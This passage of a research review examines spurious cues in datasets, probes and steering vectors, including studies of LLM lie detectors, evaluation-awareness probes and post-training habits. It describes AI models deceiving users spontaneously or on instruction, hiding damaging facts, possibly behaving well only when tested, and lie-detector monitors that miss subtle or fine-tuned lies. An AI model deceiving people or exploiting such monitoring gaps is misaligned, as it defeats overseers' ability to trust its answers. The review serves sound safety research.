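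For example, suppose correct answers in the dataset tend to be longer and to contain more negations. One pair has the correct answer "No, bats are not blind" (two negations, five words) and the incorrect answer "Bats are blind because they live in dark caves" (no negations, nine words). If the standard deviation is 0.7 negations and the weight is 0.8, negation adds 0.8 × 2/0.7 = 2.3 to the pair's score. Length adds nothing because the correct answer is shorter. When only the incorrect answer is negated, negation adds nothing either, so the procedure tends to keep such counterexamples.

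Refitting after each removal matters a lot. When Namjoo and colleagues scored all the pairs only once and removed them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. The restoring step also matters, since it returned 89 of the 403 pairs removed from the original 790, leaving 476 pairs with an AUC of 0.528. A stricter threshold of 0.52 would have left 408.

The check can barely detect the remaining leak (95% interval for the AUC 0.503 to 0.557, p = 0.048). But the procedure used the same check to select these pairs, so the low AUC partly reflects that selection, and a different check could find more leakage. Logistic regression on these features mainly detects differences in averages, so it would miss a set in which correct answers were either very short or very long and incorrect ones were all of medium length. It would also miss cues that work only in combination.

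The deletions are uneven across topics. The cleaned set keeps 78 of 100 pairs in the general misconceptions category and all 11 about location, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics. The right answer to a question about a superstition is often a denial, so removing that cue removes much of the topic. A researcher who wants to cover superstitions would have to write new pairs.

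### Comparison with AFLite

AFLite, an older adversarial filtering algorithm, does not need a list of cues. It represents each text by an embedding, a list of numbers produced by a fixed language model, and trains many linear classifiers on random parts of the data. It then removes the examples whose labels these classifiers predict most reliably, and repeats the process. Namjoo and colleagues adapted it to pairs, training 64 classifiers and removing ten pairs per round.

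| Method, keeping 476 pairs | AUC of the six features | Rank correlation with full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Audit-Prune | 0.528 | 0.915 |
| AFLite | 0.603 | 0.951 |
| Random selection | 0.715 | 0.945 |

Audit-Prune removed more of the six-feature leak than AFLite, as expected, because it minimises that leak. AFLite removed over half of the leak without being given the features, but it can also delete pairs that are easy only because the embedding contains knowledge of the facts. A fairer comparison would use cues that neither method had targeted.

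The last column gives the correlation between each subset's ranking of 14 open-weight language models and the full benchmark's ranking. Audit-Prune's correlation is slightly lower, but 4 of 50 random subsets of the same size had even lower correlations. The change in ranking could therefore come from removing the cues or from using fewer questions.

### Probes trained on the cleaned pairs

Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether cleaner training data lead to better classifiers. They trained linear probes on the activations or embeddings of nine language models, using the full 790 pairs, a random 476, or the cleaned 476. They tested the probes on two new sets of 131 pairs written by a language model, and counted a pair as correct when the probe gave the true answer the higher score.

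The flipped set reverses the cues, so the false answers start with a negation, contain a hedge and are longer than the true ones, which are short and positive. For the natural set, the writer model was instructed to ignore such features. The averages in the table are calculated from the nine published scores.

| Classifier | Flipped: full | Flipped: random | Flipped: cleaned | Natural: full | Natural: random | Natural: cleaned |
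|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine probes | 48.6% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 62.9% | 61.4% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 63.6% | 61.1% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% | 53.4% | 52.5% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 62.4% | 58.8% |
| Six surface features only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 67.9% |

With the number of training pairs held at 476, cleaning raised the average score on the flipped set by nearly 16 points and lowered it on the natural set by less than one. This result is the most relevant to a researcher with a few hundred examples because it separates the effect of balance from that of dataset size. Compared with training on the full 790 pairs, training on the cleaned set significantly improved five of the nine probes on the flipped set and did not significantly change any on the natural set.

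The cleaned probes still average only 58.5%, not far above chance, and the Llama probe remained below chance. The test itself may cause some of the errors, because a false answer with two or three negations is hard to interpret even for a model that ignores style. An automatic check also flagged 40 of the flipped pairs because the restyled false answer might no longer make the same claim as its plain version. Namjoo and colleagues kept these pairs after verifying all the answers against sources.

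The classifier that used only surface features got every flipped pair wrong, even after training on the cleaned data. The cleaned pairs still have a slight association in the original direction, which is enough to misrank every flipped pair because those pairs reverse all the main cues together. A threshold of 0.53 therefore limits how much a model gains from the cues on similar data, but not how badly it can do when they reverse.

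The same classifier scored 67.9% on the natural set after cleaning, higher than any of the nine cleaned probes. So the natural pairs have their own surface leak, despite the instructions to the writer model, and a probe could score above 60% on them without representing truth.

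## Lie detectors, evaluation probes and chat models

Some probes are meant for safety work, such as lie detectors, which predict from a model's activations whether its answer is a lie. A developer could use one to monitor a model or to decide which answers a person should check. Lies that models tell unprompted are hard to collect in large numbers, so researchers usually elicit them, often by instructing a model to lie. The instruction then correlates with the label, much as negation does in the 200 answers.

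### Detecting tests or detecting their format

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave well only when tested, so several groups have looked for signs of it by training linear probes to separate test prompts from user prompts. The test prompts usually come from benchmarks and contain multiple-choice options or set problems, while the user prompts are free text, so a probe can separate them by layout alone.

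Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, first trained a standard probe of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark questions were longer (a median of 248 characters, against 113), so Devbunova divided the lengths into 30 bands and drew equal numbers of both kinds from each band. Devbunova then trained a second probe on crossed data, which added evaluation prompts in a casual format and deployment prompts in a benchmark format. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that the probes classified as evaluations.

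| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | Opening lines from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten by a language model | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned the benchmark format. It classified 94.5% of the user prompts as evaluations when they were rewritten in a benchmark layout, but almost none when they were rewritten in an academic tone without that layout.

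A fault in the rewriting at first hid part of this effect. The language model sometimes filled in an answer, and the probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites. After Devbunova removed the answers, the probe flagged 94% to 95%.

The drop to 7.2% is good evidence that the crossed probe relied far less on format, but much weaker evidence that it detects evaluation. Every deployment prompt in the crossed data came from ShareGPT and no evaluation prompt did, so a prompt's source still predicts its label. Devbunova tested the crossed probe on a random fifth of the same pool, so the test prompts have the same problem.

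Joint balancing crosses two properties but doesn't control for a third. Among the prompts in benchmark format, a language model had written all the deployment prompts, while the evaluation prompts came from existing benchmarks. Among the casual prompts, the evaluation prompts were shorter, because Devbunova matched lengths only for the standard probe's training data. These evaluation prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a set of dialogues for testing reasoning. An opening line with no question attached hardly looks like a test, and Devbunova calls this part of the design an approximation. The standard probe flagged none of these lines, which may have been correct, and the crossed probe may have reached 100% by recognising MuTual.

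Both probes also classified as deployment all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing models. This isn't a clear failure, because a harmful request can look the same whether a tester or a user sends it. But it isn't evidence that the crossed probe recognises tests from a new source either. A more convincing experiment would leave one source of each kind out of training and test the probe on those.

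### System prompts that reveal the label

Lie detectors have a similar problem with system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three language models to 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question twice, once truthfully as a helpful assistant and once falsely in a role whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer as the default assistant. They concede that a role-playing model isn't clearly deceiving anyone, but its user gets the same false information.

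In these data, the system prompt alone predicts the label. Every truthful answer follows "You are a helpful assistant", and every false one follows a line such as "You are a staunch flat-earther". A language model's activations for an answer depend on all the text before it, so a probe on the answer can predict the label by detecting the role rather than whether the claim is true.

The shared-persona test removes this cue by putting both answers after the same role prompt, as if the model had given each one in that role. For example, when the question is whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the system prompt describes a conspiracy theorist in both cases, and only the answer differs.

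This change also reverses two other cues. In the original data, the truthful answer was more probable in 83% of pairs. After the conspiracy theorist's prompt, the model would normally give the false answer, and the truthful answer breaks the instruction to play the role. A probe that uses probability or obedience will therefore tend to score below chance.

### Three more reversed cues

To separate these explanations, von Klinski and colleagues built three more test sets, each reversing one cue. The first reverses likelihood. The model sees a long quiz in which wrong answers earn points and nearly all the earlier answers are wrong, so another wrong answer is the likely continuation. The second reverses the belief of a persona. The system prompt describes someone called Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but allows the model to disagree with her. The third reverses compliance with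 an instruction. The model has to put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidate answers are "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, and "[11]".

The researchers tested eight published probes and a chat version of one of them. The table identifies each probe by its training data and gives its AUC for ranking truthful answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood reversed | Belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
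|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Simple facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| "Honest" or "untruthful" instruction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| "Honest" or "dishonest" instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
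| DolusChat (true and false replies to one prompt) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| One question, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| One question, "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With separate prompts, six of the nine older probes had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94. With a shared persona, two of those six fell below chance. Both were trained on data in which an instruction to be honest or dishonest matched the label. The two that barely changed, the chat version of the simple-facts probe and the DolusChat probe, were trained on true and false replies to the same instructions. These results are consistent with label leakage through the prompt, although the third probe trained with honesty instructions fell only to 0.824.

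Compliance caused the most trouble, with eight of the nine older probes scoring below chance. The ninth ranked answers the wrong way round with separate prompts and on the belief test, so it was not a success either. Lying had one of the lowest ratings among the 37 features in the planted-cue experiments, so it is not surprising that probes trained to detect lies responded to something else.

A probe can respond to truth and still have an AUC near zero. Suppose its score adds 1 point for a true answer and 1.1 for a compliant one. In the compliance test, every true answer gets 1 and every false answer gets 1.1, so the AUC is 0, although truth has nearly as much weight as compliance. This may be what happened with the DolusChat probe, whose AUC was 0.032 on the compliance test but 0.901 with a shared persona, where the truthful answer also goes against the system prompt.

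### What the decorrelated training data changed

The new probe in the last row was trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, in three equally weighted formats. In two of them, the user asks for a fact and the reply is a true or false statement, either affirmative or negated. In the third, the system prompt tells the model to always answer "No" when the right answer is "Yes", or the reverse. The right answer is still labeled "honest", even though it violates the instruction and the model assigns it a probability below 1%.

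This balancing is only partial. If a false statement counts as disobeying the request for a fact, compliance matches truth in two thirds of the training data and conflicts with it in one third. The probe still passed the compliance test perfectly, so counterexamples in a third of the data were enough here. Similarly, in the worked maximum-margin example, 25 counterexamples out of 100 left only a small weight on the cue.

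The three perfect scores are weak evidence of general reliability, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to separate those cues from truth, as they point out. The persona results are more informative, since the training data contain no personas. With a shared persona, the new probe's AUC was 0.976, compared with 0.885 for the most similar older probe. The older probe's data also lacked the chemical elements, so the forced wrong answers may not account for the whole gain.

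The list is probably still missing a cue. On a different model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three reversed sets, but its AUC with a shared persona was only 0.171. None of the cues of likelihood, persona belief or compliance with a formatting rule seems to explain this result.

### Lies that nobody requested

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues studied a way to use lie detectors during training in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). Expensive, reliable reviewers judge the answers that the detector flags as suspicious, and cheap reviewers, who tend to prefer a plausible lie, judge the rest. The model then learns from the reviewers' preferences. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception after training was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion.

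The detector has to suit the data, however. A detector trained on a different dataset, MASK, falsely flagged about half of the honest DolusChat answers when set to catch 99% of the lies for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Breaking down the test data revealed another weakness. In each DolusChat scenario, an AI system knows a damaging fact that it might hide from the user. The researchers had two Llama models write truthful and deceptive answers. They obtained most of the deceptive answers by adding an instruction to deceive, but in the rest the model deceived without one. The paired AUC in the table is the probability that the detector scores a deceptive answer higher than the truthful answer from the same scenario.

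| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers in the test set | 2,979 | 2,928 |
| Of these, spontaneous | 271 | 122 |
| AUC on all answers | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Paired AUC on spontaneous lies, detector trained on the model's own answers | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Paired AUC on spontaneous lies, detector trained on the original DolusChat | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Spontaneous lies flagged | 9% | 2% |

For prompted lies, the paired AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00. The overall AUC hides this difference because spontaneous lies are rare. If the detector for the larger model ranked every prompted lie perfectly and the 122 spontaneous ones at random, its overall AUC would still be 0.979.

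The gap does not seem to come from the detectors learning to recognise the instruction to deceive. A detector trained on the original DolusChat showed the same gap, and it could not have learned that cue because the true and false replies there share a system prompt.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the spontaneous lies were subtler. In one scenario, a refugee shelter had received only 60% of its promised food. The "deceptive" answer admits that the delivery was 40% short but claims that the programme is meeting 82% of its commitments. In another, the deceptive answer discloses a security failure in almost the same words as the truthful one. Some of these misses may therefore reflect doubtful labels. Even so, a high score on requested lies is poor evidence that a detector would catch subtle ones.

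*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a comparable gap for lies learned through fine-tuning. On prompted lies from 31 open-weight models, all four of its detectors did better as the models became more capable. But the detectors transferred poorly to 13 models trained to lie, even though those models' written reasoning confirmed that they believed something other than what they said.

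### Imbalance in steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it generates text, for example to make it more truthful or more cheerful. The usual method takes the average activation for examples with the desired behaviour and subtracts the average for examples without it. Suppose a cue shifts activations by a fixed vector d, and occurs in a share p₁ of the first group and p₂ of the second. The result is

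v = q + (p₁ − p₂)d

where q is the part that comes from the behaviour itself. If q has length 1, d has length 3, and the cue occurs in 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, the cue contributes 2.4 to the vector and the behaviour only 1. A trained classifier can learn from counterexamples to discount a cue, but subtracting averages involves no such learning. The contamination shrinks in proportion to the imbalance and disappears only when the two shares are equal.

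*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes an extreme case in which the cue is the label itself. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to decide whether one statement entails or contradicts another. It almost always answered "entailment", so it got nearly all the entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions. One contradiction was "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Alice is married to Alice". Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from the difference between the model's successes and failures. Since the successes were entailments and nearly all the failures were contradictions, the vector mainly captured the difference between the labels.

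Yuan and Vlachos's steering vector changed which label the model gave but did not improve its reasoning. When they applied it only to contradictions, the model labelled all of them correctly. On 500 entailments, however, the vector reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model labelled 298 of them as contradictions. Adding the vector only at the final label was enough to correct the model's answers on the contradictions, while adding it only during the written reasoning corrected none.

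One possible remedy is class-balanced subtraction, which equalises the mix of labels in the two groups before subtracting. Yuan and Vlachos propose it as a candidate for their audit and do not claim that it works. It could not have been used with this model, because the model got no contradictions right and so there were none to add to the successes.

Some of the published results also conflict. The text reports that no steering strength fixed the contradictions without ruining the entailments, but a table shows 100% accuracy on the full dataset for strengths from 0.25 to 1. The paper's derivation also implies that the vector should push the model towards "entailment", the opposite of the reported effect. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect needs replication.

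Topic can contaminate a vector in the same way. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, built two sets of examples of equal size for ten concepts, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of the examples from a single topic. They made each vector by subtracting the average over all the concepts from the average for the target concept. With the skewed examples, the vector's cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so topic accounted for about 72% of its squared length. The skew also lowered the steered text's score from 0.565 to 0.306, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines expression of the concept, fluency and attention to the user's request.

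Deleting the topic direction from the skewed vector restored the score to 0.583, but this requires topic labels. Xenos and colleagues' own method, which doesn't need topic labels, finds directions along which the target concept's examples vary more than those of the other concepts, and keeps only the part of the vector along those directions. This reduced the cosine to 0.071 and gave a score of 0.543.

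A researcher who can't rebalance her examples may therefore be able to repair most of the damage afterwards, at least in a small experiment with a planted skew. The method can identify a topic as irrelevant only if the topic also varies among the examples of other concepts. A topic that occurred only with the target concept would probably remain part of that concept.

### Odd habits of chat models

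Post-training turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. Developers assemble the training data from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), Murray, Qi and colleagues argue that models also learn the incidental features of each dataset and later respond to those features. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, answered "No" in all 20 trials when asked "Is 2+5=7?", but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?". In a similar case, it called a sum incorrect and then gave the same sum as the correction.

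The researchers found such failures with an automated search. One language model writes prompts with random combinations of features, a second scores the responses for a chosen fault, and the search continues with the features of the prompts that produced the worst responses. The search found failures in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which have since released newer models. Because the search looks for failures, its results don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made the failures much rarer in Claude models.

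The researchers had no post-training data for these commercial models, so they could not trace the failures to a source. They turned to Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its training data, including about 940,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. For their tracing tool, a language model wrote short descriptions of every training prompt and response. Given a faulty response, the tool finds the 1,000 descriptions of training responses most similar to the fault and counts the kinds of prompt they belong to.

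Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate language. Of the 1,000 closest matches, 831 belonged to prompts with highly formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. This is only a rough correlation, because the tool does not adjust for how common each kind of prompt is in the whole dataset.

Changing the prompt provides stronger evidence. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths data. In the same dataset, 65% of responses use sympy, a software library that Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other maths problems without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it made up the library's output. LaTeX in the prompt therefore makes the model use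 sympy more often, but this experiment alone can't prove that this dataset caused the behaviour.

Murray and colleagues retrained models to study two habits, one of which was rejecting true premises. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct a false premise, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model had learned to reject true premises in questions of the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers trained new models with varying numbers of these examples and of similar questions with true premises. Removing false-premise examples or adding true-premise ones reduced the denials of true facts, and the models still rejected more than 90% of false premises.

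Adding true premises means adding counterexamples, so this tests balancing within a realistic training mix. The 250 examples belong to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to push back against users. Leaving out the rest of that dataset also lowered the rate of denials, so the 250 examples were not the only cause.

The other habit was harmless. Tülu 3 often ended its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that ends 93% of the training examples of that kind. Models trained without the phrase never used it, and the others used it more often when more of their training examples contained it.

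The evidence that these two habits come from training data is strong, at least for supervised fine-tuning. The retraining did not include the reinforcement learning that normally follows. In the released versions of Tülu 3, later stages strengthened some learned habits and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

A few hundred examples can evidently establish a shortcut even in a huge dataset if little else in it covers the same kind of prompt, so anyone fine-tuning on only a few hundred examples should be wary. The 250 false premises make up less than 0.03% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. Another 220 examples taught the model that Ai2 had created it, and it then sometimes credited Ai2 with other companies' models.

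### Found cues and planted cues

The cue word "elucidate" in Tülu 3's coding data and the response of lie detectors to compliance were both unintended. Researchers found these cues by examining datasets and probes that others had built for ordinary purposes. A planted-cue experiment can't discover such cues because it tests only the ones the experimenter chose, which may be more blatant than real ones.

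Case studies are worse than planted-cue experiments at measuring the effect of a single cue. Several cues usually change together, as probability and obedience do in the shared-persona test, and the original training data may be unavailable. A researcher who plants a cue can measure the effect of adding ten more counterexamples. Murray and colleagues' retraining experiments combine some advantages of both designs, because they start from a habit of a released model and then vary the examples suspected of causing it.
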